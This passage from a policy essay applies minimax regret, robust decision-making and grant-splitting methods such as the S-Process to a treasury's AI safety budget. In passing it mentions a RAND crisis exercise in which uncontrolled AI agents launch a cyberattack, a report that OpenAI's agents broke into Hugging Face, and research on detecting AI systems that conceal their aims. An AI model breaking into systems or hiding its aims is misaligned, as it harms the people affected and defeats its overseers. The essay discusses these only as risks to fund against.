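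In the fast future, the best budget is £1 billion a year, with a net benefit of £23.6 billion. Spending £250 million a year yields £14.3 billion, so its regret is £9.3 billion. The treasury can work out the rest in the same way, including the staged plan of £50 million a year for two years, followed by £1 billion a year if the fast future arrives and nothing if it doesn't:

| Plan | Regret in slow (£ billion) | Middle | Fast | Largest regret |
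|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| £50 million a year | 0.5 | 0.2 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| £250 million a year | 2.5 | 1.7 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| £1 billion a year | 10.0 | 8.3 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Staged plan | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Among the four fixed budgets, the minimax regret choice is £250 million a year. If the staged plan is included, it becomes the choice instead, because its largest regret is smaller, at £6.5 billion.

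Unlike maximin, minimax regret gives the same answer whether outcomes are measured as total losses or net benefits. Regret compares plans within each possible future, so deaths that no plan prevents cancel out. The rule also gives some weight to both spending too little on a serious danger and spending too much on a small one.

But the result for the fixed budgets depends heavily on the assumption that the average resident has a 2% chance of dying in the fast future. Under that assumption, the £250 million budget beats the £1 billion one by only £0.7 billion. At 2.1%, the rule would select £1 billion a year, and at 0.8% it would select £50 million. The advisers therefore still have to agree on how bad the fast future would be, even though they no longer have to agree on how likely it is.

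Minimax regret also ignores anything the advisers do know about likelihood. If both thought the fast future had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the table and the choice would stay the same.

### Using a range of probabilities

The advisers may be able to agree on a range of probabilities, even if they can't agree on a single number. Economists have studied choices of this kind since 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability explains this, because anyone who thinks red has less than a 50% chance in the second urn should prefer that urn when betting on black.

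Ambiguity aversion is this preference for known odds over unknown ones. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that accounts for it. The decision-maker takes a set $P$ of plausible probabilities, finds each plan's lowest expected value across the set, and chooses the plan for which this is highest:

$$\max_a \min_{p \in P} E_p[v(a)]$$

If the set contains one probability, this is the ordinary expected-value rule. If it contains every possible probability, it is maximin.

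Suppose the treasury accepts any chance of the fast future from 10% to 40%, and divides the rest equally between the slow and middle futures. If officials count net benefits, the most pessimistic assumption is 10%, because the programmes are then most likely to waste money, and the best fixed budget is £50 million a year. If they count total losses, the most pessimistic assumption is 40%, and the best fixed budget is £250 million a year. The two budgets are closer than under maximin because the range of probabilities is narrower, but ministers still have to choose whether to guard against low net benefits or high total losses.

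Of the five plans in the table, the staged plan has the highest expected value if the chance of the fast future is anywhere between about 1% and 58%. An adviser who puts that chance at 5% and another who puts it at 50% can therefore support the same plan without settling their disagreement.

### How RAND tests a plan

RAND, a US policy research organisation, developed robust decision-making to find plans like this in much more complicated problems. Analysts test candidate plans against many possible futures and prefer those that do acceptably in most. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this with the usual practice of agreeing on a forecast and then finding the best plan for it. When people dispute the forecast, they may argue about it indefinitely, or choose a plan that fails because the forecast was wrong.

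The method has four steps, which the participants repeat as often as they need to:

1. The people responsible for the decision set out their goals, the choices open to them and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run each plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate the plan's failures from its successes.
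4. The decision-makers weigh the cost of protecting against those conditions, and either revise the plan or accept the weakness.

In 2007, RAND tested a 25-year plan by the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. The agency planned to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but the plan didn't account for climate change. RAND used 200 sets of assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water and the agency's ability to carry out its projects. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in 120 of the 200 cases.

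Most of these failures, in which the plan became very expensive, happened because three changes occurred together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount of rainwater soaking into the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. When only one or two of these changes occurred, the plan usually did not fail.

RAND then tested a version with the same early projects, in which the agency would compare supply with demand every five years and take further action if the gap grew too large. This reduced failures to about 30. The agency chose a plan that also expanded recycling and the storage of water from wet years, which reduced failures to 25. Lempert and colleagues report that even people who doubted climate change supported the plan.

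That is encouraging for the treasury's triggers, since most of the improvement came from agreeing in advance to check and respond. But 12.5% is not the new plan's chance of failing, because nobody claimed that the 200 cases were equally likely. The result also comes from RAND's own model, so it doesn't measure how much money the agency saved.

A RAND study of terrorism insurance by Lempert and colleagues shows how one hidden assumption can decide the answer. In 2007, Congress debated and then renewed a law under which the federal government would cover insurers' losses from very large attacks. During the debate, RAND varied 17 uncertain inputs to see whether renewal would save taxpayers money. The result depended most on the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses and on how much compensation Congress would give uninsured owners afterwards. The Congressional Budget Office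 and the US Treasury had assumed no compensation and concluded that the law would cost taxpayers money. RAND found that almost any other assumption about compensation reversed that conclusion.

### Testing the treasury's plan

The treasury can do a small version of this exercise by hand. Its staged plan relies on a trigger that goes off after two years, so officials should test what happens if the trigger fails to detect the fast future, or if the important decisions are made by the end of year two. In the second case, they assume that the treasury would cancel any later spending.

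They also test two revisions. One starts at £1 billion a year and stops after two years if the trigger hasn't gone off. The other starts at £1 billion but falls to £250 million a year instead of stopping. If the trigger misses the fast future, officials assume that this last plan would still remove 0.8% of the risk. The middle future never produces the largest regret, so it doesn't appear in the table:

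| Plan | Slow (£ billion) | Fast, trigger works | Fast, trigger fails | Fast, decisions by end of year two | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £250 million a year for ten years | 2.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| £1 billion a year for ten years | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| £50 million for two years, then £1 billion or nothing | 0.1 | 6.5 | 22.6 | 11.0 | 22.6 |
| £1 billion for two years, then £1 billion or nothing | 2.0 | 0 | 11.6 | 0 | 11.6 |
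| £1 billion for two years, then £1 billion or £250 million | 4.0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 | 5.2 |

The original staged plan now looks like the worst of the five. Its main weakness is that it stops completely if the trigger fails. Starting with a larger budget doesn't fix that, but continuing at £250 million does. The last plan would have the smallest maximum regret of the five if it removed more than about 0.65% of the risk when the trigger failed.

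With a 20% chance of the fast future and a perfect trigger, the last plan is worth £1.5 billion on average, compared with £3.3 billion for the original staged plan. By choosing the last plan, ministers would give up £1.8 billion on average to protect against a trigger that fails or comes too late. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how far they trust the trigger.

All the plans also depend on how large the danger is and how well the research works, and no spending schedule can make up for research that doesn't work. Even when the trigger works, the original staged plan covers its cost in the fast future only if it reduces the average resident's chance of dying by about 1 in 17,000. Under the treasury's assumptions, the reduction is 1 in 5,600. The plan would therefore fail to cover its cost if the danger were a third as large as assumed, if research were a third as effective, or if each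 were a little over half as large as assumed. The three plans that start at £1 billion also assume that the field can use the money immediately, so the next round of tests should limit first-year spending to what good teams could use.

### What researchers have done for AI

Nobody appears to have published a full robust decision-making analysis of an AI safety budget. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI governance has neglected this kind of thinking and concentrates on preventing failures instead of preparing for them. It proposes a public registry in which AI companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios. The registry would reveal gaps and conflicts between their plans, but it would not test how well the plans work.

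*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes software that would test AI policies against tens of thousands of scenarios. Its author didn't know of anyone already doing this, and warned that think tanks might not have time to use the software. If they all adopted the same model, they might all miss the same danger.

Some groups have tried parts of the method. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing out a plausible future in which a proposal improves matters, asking at each stage what would happen next. When the group did this for its own proposal of a pause agreed between the US and China, it realised that the two countries would need technology to check each other's compliance. Much of that technology didn't yet exist, so the group moved work on verification earlier in the scenario. This is a good way to find holes in a plan, but it follows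 one path at a time, and the group warns against relying too much on a single scenario.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of RAND's crisis exercises about advanced AI. Participants in four groups played senior US officials responding to a huge cyberattack, which turned out to be the work of AI agents that nobody controlled. The groups' preferred responses depended heavily on whether they blamed China, terrorists or AI, but they wanted much the same preparations: the ability to analyse AI systems quickly, more resilient infrastructure and a response plan written beforehand. This is some evidence that these preparations are robust to uncertainty about the attacker. It doesn't show that they are robust to different kinds of AI progress, because every group faced the same crisis.

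One reason there is no full study is that RAND's water model could draw on knowledge of rainfall and aquifers, and there is no similar knowledge of how research spending affects the risk from AI. Analysts can vary their assumptions about that effect, as the treasury did, but the result may be little more than a list of conditions under which each budget works. That would still be useful, since ministers could see which conditions their choice depended on.

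### Minimax regret inside an AI company

The closest published work, a November 2026 paper by Gan, is about dividing computing power within an AI company, not public money. In the paper, a regulator must fix the shares for capability research, safety research and customers before anyone knows how safety research works. The company starts with 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The regulator can change these shares, but customers may lose at most about two months' worth of normal service, and no advance in capability may be delayed by more than 12 months.

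Gan considers 13 possibilities for how safety research works. In some, it produces knowledge at half or a quarter of the expected rate. In others, the knowledge loses some of its value as models become stronger, safety work also speeds up capability research, or the danger continues after AI surpasses the best human experts. For each possibility, Gan calculates the lowest chance of catastrophe that a fully informed regulator could achieve. The regret of a rule chosen in advance is the number of percentage points by which its chance of catastrophe exceeds that minimum.

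In the main version, the rule with the smallest maximum regret gives 50% of computing to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers. Its regret is zero in the ten cases where safety work doesn't speed up capability. Its maximum regret, 5.9 points, occurs in a case where safety work does speed up capability. Customers benefit from the faster progress, so a regulator who had known this could have moved more of their computing to safety without exceeding the limit on lost services.

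This version assumes that customers can use all the computing freed when capability research ends. If they can't, they lose less from a delay in AI, and the best rule instead takes computing from capability research, whose share falls to 41%. Safety gets 14%, and the worst regret is 4.9 points.

The strength of safety research can decide whether the treasury should spend anything at all, but it makes little difference to Gan's regulator because Gan fixes the allowance of lost services in advance. The regulator will use the whole allowance whether research is strong or weak, and only has to decide how. The treasury is still deciding how much to spend, so Gan's 14.5% does not help it set a budget.

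A rule can have low regret and still leave a high risk of catastrophe. If the danger continues at full strength after AI surpasses the experts, the chosen rule leaves a 99.25% chance of catastrophe but has zero regret, because no available rule would have done better. Measuring regret in percentage points can also mislead when the risk is this high. Reducing the risk from 99% to 98% doubles the chance of survival, but counts the same as reducing it from 51% to 50%. Gan acknowledges that another measure could rank the rules differently in the most dangerous cases.

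The assumed 75% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, not from data. The model also includes only one company, which obeys the regulator, and only rules that keep each share constant. The paper is most useful for showing that one can apply minimax regret to AI safety and find out which uncertainties matter.

### "No-regrets" lists

Policy advisers often use a less formal version of these ideas. After its discussion with policymakers and experts, the Federation of American Scientists published six options that it thought could help manage the risks from advanced AI:

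- defining AI systems by what they can do, with observable warning signs
- building the government's own ability to test models
- planning for emergencies and rehearsing them
- sharing information regularly with AI companies
- creating a central hub to coordinate the government's response, partly modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center
- working more closely with allies

Many of the participants had called for "no-regrets" actions, but taken literally, no action that costs money qualifies. Even the treasury's £50 million programme has a regret of £0.5 billion in the slow future. "Low-regret" would be more accurate, and whether an option fits that description depends on its cost. A planning exercise is cheap, and RAND designed one that takes two hours and requires no preparation from participants. A new coordination hub could cost far more, but the Federation's list doesn't include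 costs or compare how the options would perform in different futures.

A bigger problem is that these lists tend to be based only on the regret of acting unnecessarily. The £50 million programme looks very safe on that test because it can never lose more than £0.5 billion. But in the fast future its regret is £18.5 billion, because the treasury should have spent much more. A government could adopt every cheap measure on a list and still be badly unprepared. No-regrets measures are a reasonable place to start, but a treasury can't use them to decide how much spending is enough.

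RAND's recent *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* recommends an approach close to maximin. It criticises US policymakers for seeing major trends coming but failing to plan for the most challenging forms they could take. Assuming the worst is good advice for a contingency plan, which costs little until someone uses it. It is much less helpful for setting a budget, because there is always a worse possible future that would justify spending more.

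Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the US to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, while keeping as many long-term options open as possible. This advice combines concern about the worst case with option value. They write about conflict between countries and recommend making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Public research into AI safety could also help avoid disaster and keep options open, but a treasury would still have to work out which projects do so and how much to spend on them.

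In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) suggest two conditions that people with opposing strategies should all want: a society in which people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and enough international stability to build such a society. This is similar to the first step of robust decision-making, in which participants agree on their goals. The paper does not take the later steps, which test plans against futures where they might fail.

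Jackson comes closer to testing a strategy in several futures. The four range from one in which the benefits of AI far exceed the damage from accidents and misuse to one in which the damage far exceeds the benefits. Resilience helps in all of them, and matters most when AI does the most damage. In one illustration, a country that adopts advanced AI later than its rival, but suffers 5% less damage from it, eventually overtakes the rival. However, the illustration leaves out the cost of the measures that reduce the damage, and the country would be better off without them if they cost more than they saved.

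Jackson also deliberately leaves out human extinction and extreme abundance. That is reasonable for a paper about competition between countries and companies, but those are the futures that would most affect an AI safety budget.

### Who chooses the futures?

Critics can fairly say that these methods only move the argument, from how likely each future is to which futures belong on the list. Leaving one out can change the answer. In the treasury's own tests, the staged plan was the best when officials considered three futures and the worst after they added a fourth in which the trigger failed.

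The revised plan has the same problem. Suppose officials add a slow future in which the trigger goes off by mistake and nobody notices for ten years. The revised plan would then waste £10 billion, and the steady budget of £250 million a year would again have the smallest maximum regret.

This objection is right about the rules, but it also applies to expected value. An analyst who leaves a future out of an expected-value calculation gives it a probability of zero, usually without saying so. A good robustness study at least makes such omissions easier to find, because it looks for futures in which the favoured plan fails.

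The treasury can reduce the problem by letting each side add futures to the list. The sceptic might add one in which safety research accidentally speeds up dangerous AI, a possibility that none of the futures tested so far includes. Officials should also check that each proposed future makes sense. For example, a false alarm could go unnoticed for ten years only if ministers ignored their twice-yearly reviews. If they noticed it after two years of mistaken spending and went back to £250 million a year, the revised plan would lose £5.5 billion in total, and its largest regret would again be smaller than that of any other plan. Officials should publish the choice with and without each disputed future, so that readers can see which futures change it.

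### Extreme futures

Maximin and minimax regret can both give too much influence to whoever imagines the worst disaster. Suppose the worried adviser adds a future in which AI kills a tenth of the population. Even if the trigger works, the original staged plan now has a regret of £40.1 billion. Of the five plans in the first table, minimax regret would favour £1 billion a year for ten years, whether this future had a 1 in 10 chance or a 1 in 10 million chance.

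One answer is to set a ceiling on the probability of each extreme future. If nobody thinks the future with the £40.1 billion regret has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance, that regret adds no more than about £40 million to the case for the larger budget, far less than the £10 billion that budget wastes if AI levels off. This brings probabilities back into the decision, but a rough ceiling is easier to agree on than a forecast.

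The treasury needs some ceiling because it has other dangers to pay for. The worried adviser might reject any ceiling because governments often dismiss a disaster as unlikely just before it happens. This is a fair warning against setting the ceiling too low, but as a reason to have no ceiling, it would justify almost any budget for almost any danger.

### Plans that nobody would choose

Another odd property of minimax regret is that adding a plan to the list can change the choice between two existing plans, even when nobody would choose the new one. Suppose someone proposes spending £2 billion a year, which would remove 1.6% of the risk. Its net benefit in the fast future is £24.8 billion, slightly better than the £23.6 billion from spending £1 billion. But it loses £20 billion in the slow future, so its largest regret is far too high for it to be chosen.

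The new plan still affects the others, because regret is measured against the best available plan in each future. In the fast future, the regret of spending £250 million a year rises from £9.3 billion to £10.5 billion. The largest regret of spending £1 billion stays at £10.0 billion, because it occurs in the slow future. Among the fixed budgets, the treasury would switch from £250 million to £1 billion because of a proposal it had rejected. A campaigner who wanted £1 billion could exploit this by asking for £2 billion.

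Some defenders of the rule think this is sensible. What people regret depends on what they could have done, so a new option can give them a reason to reconsider. This argument is convincing only if the option is feasible. A £2 billion programme would need about 7,700 specialists, nearly 13 times as many as worked in the field in 2025. Officials should therefore remove plans that nobody could carry out, and settle the list before they calculate any regrets.

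They can also check whether their choice stays the same when they add or remove a plan. With the £2 billion programme on the list and the original three futures, the staged plan's largest regret rises to £7.7 billion, which is still the smallest of any plan. Adding or removing a plan can't change how expected value ranks the others, because each plan's score depends only on its own results. If the advisers can agree on even a rough range of probabilities, comparing expected values across that range is safer than relying on minimax regret alone.

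## Dividing money between rival views of the future

Once ministers have chosen a total, they have to divide it, and people with different forecasts will disagree about how. Charitable foundations often face similar disputes, and some now give each side a share of the money instead of trying to decide which is right.

### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, screens causes for importance, neglectedness and tractability. A common way to combine the three is to multiply them:

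$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra pound}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share solved}} \times \frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{rise in funding}} \times \frac{\text{rise in funding}}{\text{extra pound}}$$

The first fraction on the right measures importance, the second measures tractability, and the third measures neglectedness. The increase in funding is expressed as a percentage. Suppose two safety problems are equally important and tractable, but one already gets £100 million a year and the other gets £10 million. An extra £1 million would increase funding by 1% for the first problem and 10% for the second, so it would do about ten times as much good if spent on the second.

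The screen can't settle a dispute about forecasts, because the forecast is one of its inputs. The treasury's worried adviser thinks a catastrophe is 100 times as likely as the sceptic does, so AI safety scores 100 times as high on importance under the adviser's forecast as under the sceptic's.

Coefficient Giving therefore also divides large sums between what it calls worldviews, meaning sets of assumptions about what matters and how to bring about change. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four, which respectively prioritise measurable gains in health and wellbeing, preventing global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification (2016)* gives an example of why the organisation doesn't just pick the best one. Some people think a chicken matters hardly at all compared with a human, while others think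 it matters at least 1–10% as much, and no experiment could show who is right.

Coefficient Giving also sets out the case against its policy of dividing money between worldviews. An investor who knew which stock would do best would buy only that one, and a foundation has even less reason to diversify because it can't go bankrupt in the way an investor can. Coefficient Giving replies that there may be no common scale for comparing its worldviews. Even if there were, each worldview has only so many excellent projects, so putting all the money into one would mean funding its weaker projects while better ones elsewhere went unfunded. Working in several areas also makes it easier to expand whichever later looks most promising. The organisation admits that it has no precise formula for dividing the money.

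The moral part of this argument is much weaker for a treasury with rival forecasts. Two advisers who disagree about when AI will automate research can both still measure benefits in lives saved. AI safety fits mainly within one of the four worldviews, so Coefficient Giving's division doesn't show how much should go to people who expect advanced AI soon. But the practical reasons still apply, because projects for any one future also have diminishing returns.

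Coefficient Giving also accepts that much of its work will fail, in the hope of a few very large successes, and calls this hits-based giving. Suppose a funder spends £100 million on 20 projects, each with a 10% chance of producing something worth £100 million. On average two succeed, for a benefit of £200 million. But there is a 12% chance that all 20 fail, and a public body would then find it hard to convince Parliament that it had made a good bet.

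### An algorithm for several judges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants to donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It uses a procedure called the S-Process, which lets several experts spend according to their own views without having to agree:

1. Each expert, or "recommender", states how valuable each extra dollar would be to each applicant. The first $100,000 might be very useful and the next $100,000 much less so.
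2. The donor states how valuable it would be to let each recommender allocate more money.
3. An algorithm takes turns between the recommenders, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains, and directs each one's next dollars to the applicant that person values most at that point.
4. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their figures as the round goes on.

An applicant needs strong support from only one recommender to get funding. Once that recommender has funded the applicant well, others will usually see less value in giving it more and will direct their money to other applicants.

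In 2025, twelve recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund worked in three tracks: a general main track, one focused on fairness and one focused on freedom. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that they recommended $34.33 million, well above the planned $10–20 million. All three tracks supported METR. A majority vote might have rejected the $754,000 for SecureBio, which works on biosecurity, and the $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation, because the first came entirely from the main track and the second entirely from the fairness track.

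An applicant could be everybody's third choice and get nothing. The fund partly solves this problem with a simulated recommender that averages everyone's values with equal weight. In 2025 the simulated recommender allocated $3.58 million, including $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR AI, a safety research organisation.

The S-Process doesn't give each view an equal share. The fairness and freedom tracks each had three recommenders and an expected budget of $2–4 million, but the final recommendations totalled $13.99 million in the freedom track and $1.8 million in the fairness track. Tallinn's judgements about whom to trust contributed to that difference, and he could also adjust the final amounts.

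Regranting is a simpler way to use several people's judgement. A funder gives each person a budget to grant as they see fit, which is quick and can reach researchers the funder has never heard of. SFF does something similar with its Speculation Grants. According to Granted AI, a grants listing service, these use a faster procedure, and the S-Process pays for them retrospectively. This provides a rough check on the quick decisions. In the 2025 round, SFF had already paid out $6.74 million this way, and about 9% of that exceeded what the full process later recommended for those organisations. However, the two procedures share a donor and a network of advisers, so they could easily lead to the same mistakes.

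### Splitting £100 million

Suppose the hypothetical treasury sets aside £100 million for research and asks two groups of experts to help spend it. One expects rapid progress and the other expects slow progress. They estimate the benefits of five projects, in millions of pounds:

| Project | Cost | Value to rapid group | Value to slow group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI systems that conceal their aims | 25 | 120 | 15 |
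| Computing power for checking research done by AI | 25 | 50 | 2 |
| Testing models for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| Doctoral training and new AI designs | 25 | 6 | 90 |
| Testing AI in hospitals | 25 | 4 | 40 |

If each group gets £50 million and chooses alone, the rapid group funds the work on concealed aims and the computing power. The slow group funds doctoral training and hospital testing. Nobody funds the misuse tests, although they are the only project that both groups think is worth more than it costs. Either group would have to spend all £50 million on them and give up two projects that it values more.

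Now let them trade. The rapid group gives up its computing power, the slow group gives up hospital testing, and each puts £25 million into the misuse tests. Each then gets the full benefit of the tests for half the price:

| | Total value to rapid group | Total value to slow group |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed split | 180 | 147 |
| After trading | 206 | 170 |

No other way of spending the £100 million on these projects would make both groups better off than the fixed split. When there are several, the groups need a way to choose between them. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two gains, which in this case is

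$$(R-180)(S-147)$$

where $R$ and $S$ are the package's value to the rapid and slow groups. A deal that gives one side nearly all the gain scores badly, because the other factor is close to zero.

If the treasury averaged the two groups' values, as SFF does, and funded the projects with the highest average value per pound, it would reach the same result, choosing the work on concealed aims, doctoral training and the misuse tests. Averaging is simpler than bargaining, but it encourages each group to exaggerate the value of its favourite projects. Bargaining has a similar problem, because a group can pretend not to care about a shared project in the hope that the other will pay for more of it.

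Funding only what both groups support would be a mistake here, because ministers would spend £50 million on the misuse tests and leave out each group's first choice.

### Loans, bets and parliaments

Groups with rival views can also trade over time. The rapid group wants to spend quickly, whereas doctoral training needs steady funding for years. The slow group could lend the rapid group £20 million now in return for a larger share of the next budget. Both might welcome this, since the rapid group thinks later money will matter less and the slow group expects to have plenty of time to use it. But the next government might not honour the loan.

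The two groups could also bet on their forecasts. Suppose each puts £20 million into a reserve. If an agreed trigger for AI taking over research is met by the end of 2028, the rapid group gets all £40 million. Otherwise, the slow group gets it. If the rapid group puts the chance of this trigger being met at 80% and the slow group puts it at 20%, each expects to control £32 million on average instead of £20 million. They can't both be right, so ministers shouldn't count those expected gains as real money. But the bet directs money to the group whose forecast turned out better. Its main drawback is that the rapid group would get the extra money two years late, when it may be much less useful.

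The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a parliament as a model for deciding between moral theories. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how plausible it is, and the delegates make deals before voting. A theory with few delegates can still win on the issue it matters most to by giving way on others. If a treasury used this model, a small group of experts with an unusual forecast could secure funding for one important project without controlling the whole programme.

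### Are fixed pots arbitrary?

*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* criticises fixed pots for two related reasons. Fixed pots can make a funder value the same thing differently depending on which pot pays for it, and can miss changes that would benefit one side without hurting the other. The £100 million example has this fault.

The sizes of the pots are also hard to justify, even if each group gets half. If the group expecting slow progress splits in two because its members disagree about why progress will stall, and ministers give every group an equal pot, people expecting slow progress will control two-thirds of the money even though nobody has changed their forecast.

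Trading answers much of the first criticism and some of the second. Suppose the rapid group had £75 million and the slow group £25 million. The rapid group would fund the misuse tests and the work on concealed aims, and the slow group would fund doctoral training. If the shares were reversed, the slow group would pay for the tests, and the same three projects would go ahead. An equal split without trade is worse for both groups than either unequal split, even though it looks fairest. With trade, all three splits fund the same projects, so ministers needn't defend an exact percentage.

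A treasury willing to put a probability on which group is right could choose the same three projects by expected value. Those three projects are the best choice if the chance that the rapid group is right is between about 18% and 67%. Above that, replacing doctoral training with the computing power gives a higher expected value, and the fixed split is not the best choice at any probability.

Separate pots still make sense when the groups can't agree on even that wide a range, or when one group would otherwise get all the money. They also keep a minority's researchers employed in case their view turns out to be right. But a treasury that uses pots should allow trades and check whether a different split would change which projects it funds.

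### Where the philanthropic money comes from

Foundations may soon have very large sums to divide, although only a small part is definitely for AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. SFF is much smaller and planned to distribute $20–40 million in 2026. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86% of SFF's previous round went to AI.

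The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to Olson (2026) in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, says the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience" and expected to invest over $1 billion across several programmes within a year. In the longer term, it plans to put a combined $25 billion into resilience and medical research. The safety of AI models is one of four areas within resilience, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation is also supporting more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*).

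Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the November 2026 IPO price. Many employees also plan to donate, but Pollard notes that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of the founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and favours AI safety among other causes. Some of this money will probably reach safety research, but nobody has said how much.

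Anthropic separately plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, if stockholders approve. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation the company had when it went public. Counting this as money for safety research would be a mistake. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that its safety research will stay inside the company because it also has commercial value, and gives help for workers affected by AI as an example of what the fund might do.

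### Donors with a stake in AI

Much of this wealth depends on the success of the companies that safety researchers are supposed to examine. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of its outside investigators. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic went public. A safety organisation may hesitate to publish something that would hurt the share price its next grant depends on, though this case doesn't show that anybody influenced Redwood's findings.

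Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, were early investors in Anthropic. Pollard reports that they moved their stake into a non-profit to avoid profiting personally. That addresses private gain, but if the non-profit still holds the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic.

The OpenAI Foundation has a structural conflict of interest. It appoints OpenAI's board, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of the company, leads its resilience programme. The foundation says it will support independent testing, so it may end up paying people to look for faults in its main asset. However, it is also unusually well placed to make a developer adopt what researchers find.

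Donations can also promote a product. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic will give at least 400 non-profits $10,000 each and free Claude credits. This may be harmless for an ordinary charity, but not for one that evaluates AI models.

One advantage of donors whose wealth depends on AI is that their shares will probably rise if AI progresses rapidly, giving them more to spend in the future where the danger is greatest. A government might therefore leave some of the emergency funding to them and concentrate on long-term projects. Relying on this would be risky, because a serious accident could make the shares collapse just as researchers needed the money. Public funding is most useful for testing the donors' own companies, where private money is least independent.

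### What a government could copy

Governments could easily divide the money this way because they already run funding competitions with separate budgets and criteria. One competition could fund research that would help if AI advances quickly, and another could fund research that would take a decade. Applicants would know the rules in advance and compete against similar projects.

Trades are harder because if officials rejected a hospital project that one panel had given up in a deal with another, the applicant could fairly complain that the decision had nothing to do with the quality of the application. The solution is to make deals about themes before inviting applications. In the £100 million example, the groups would agree to share the cost of misuse testing, and the treasury would then open a £50 million competition for it.

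The S-Process suits government better than it may appear to. Each recommender's figures give auditors a clearer record than the minutes of a committee that reached a consensus. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also lists where more money would go. A list like this would help a treasury see what it gives up by not increasing the budget.

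A government would need to change other parts of the process. Three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 were anonymous, and a government would struggle to defend giving anonymous people that much influence over public money. Experts in a small field also have conflicts of interest. Two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were recommenders in the main track in 2025, when the institute was recommended for $1.6 million. Nearly all of that came from the freedom track, but a public funder should still publish its rules on conflicts and a record of who withdrew from which decisions. Tallinn can change the final amounts because the money is his, but a minister who does so should have to explain why.

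Regranting would need even tighter limits. A government could give 20 researchers £250,000 each to award in small grants, bar them from funding their own employers or relatives, and publish every award. This would cost £5 million, so a few poor choices wouldn't endanger the programme. Letting individuals choose recipients without open competition would be hard to justify at £100 million.

A public funder can tolerate failed projects if Parliament agrees to this beforehand. The law that created ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, allows it to give particular weight to projects with large potential benefits and a high risk of failure. Auditors can then judge the whole portfolio and whether each decision was reasonable at the time, instead of treating every failed project as waste.

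Voters are entitled to a say in the values behind public spending, whereas a foundation can choose its own. Olson reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, including its interest in animal welfare and in comparing the value of different lives. A government would do better to divide money between groups with different forecasts, which people can check, than between groups with different moral philosophies. At each review, it could then move some money towards the group whose forecasts had been more accurate. The shift should be small, because accurate near-term forecasters aren't necessarily right about long-run risk.

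Finally, a government could give the pots to different organisations. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that people thinking independently in separate organisations are more likely to hedge against mistakes than the same people in one office. Britain could do this without creating a new agency by giving one pot to AISI and another to ARIA. It would have to pay for two sets of grant staff, who are already scarce in this field, but a researcher rejected by one organisation could apply to the other.

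## Testing the budget against pandemic preparedness

The treasury can also check its AI budget against the cost of preparing for a danger that governments understand better. Pandemics are the closest match because they are rare, cross borders and can kill millions of people, and most of the protection has to be in place in advance. Since Covid, economists and health officials have published detailed estimates of what that protection should cost, and there is now some evidence of how much governments were willing to pay.

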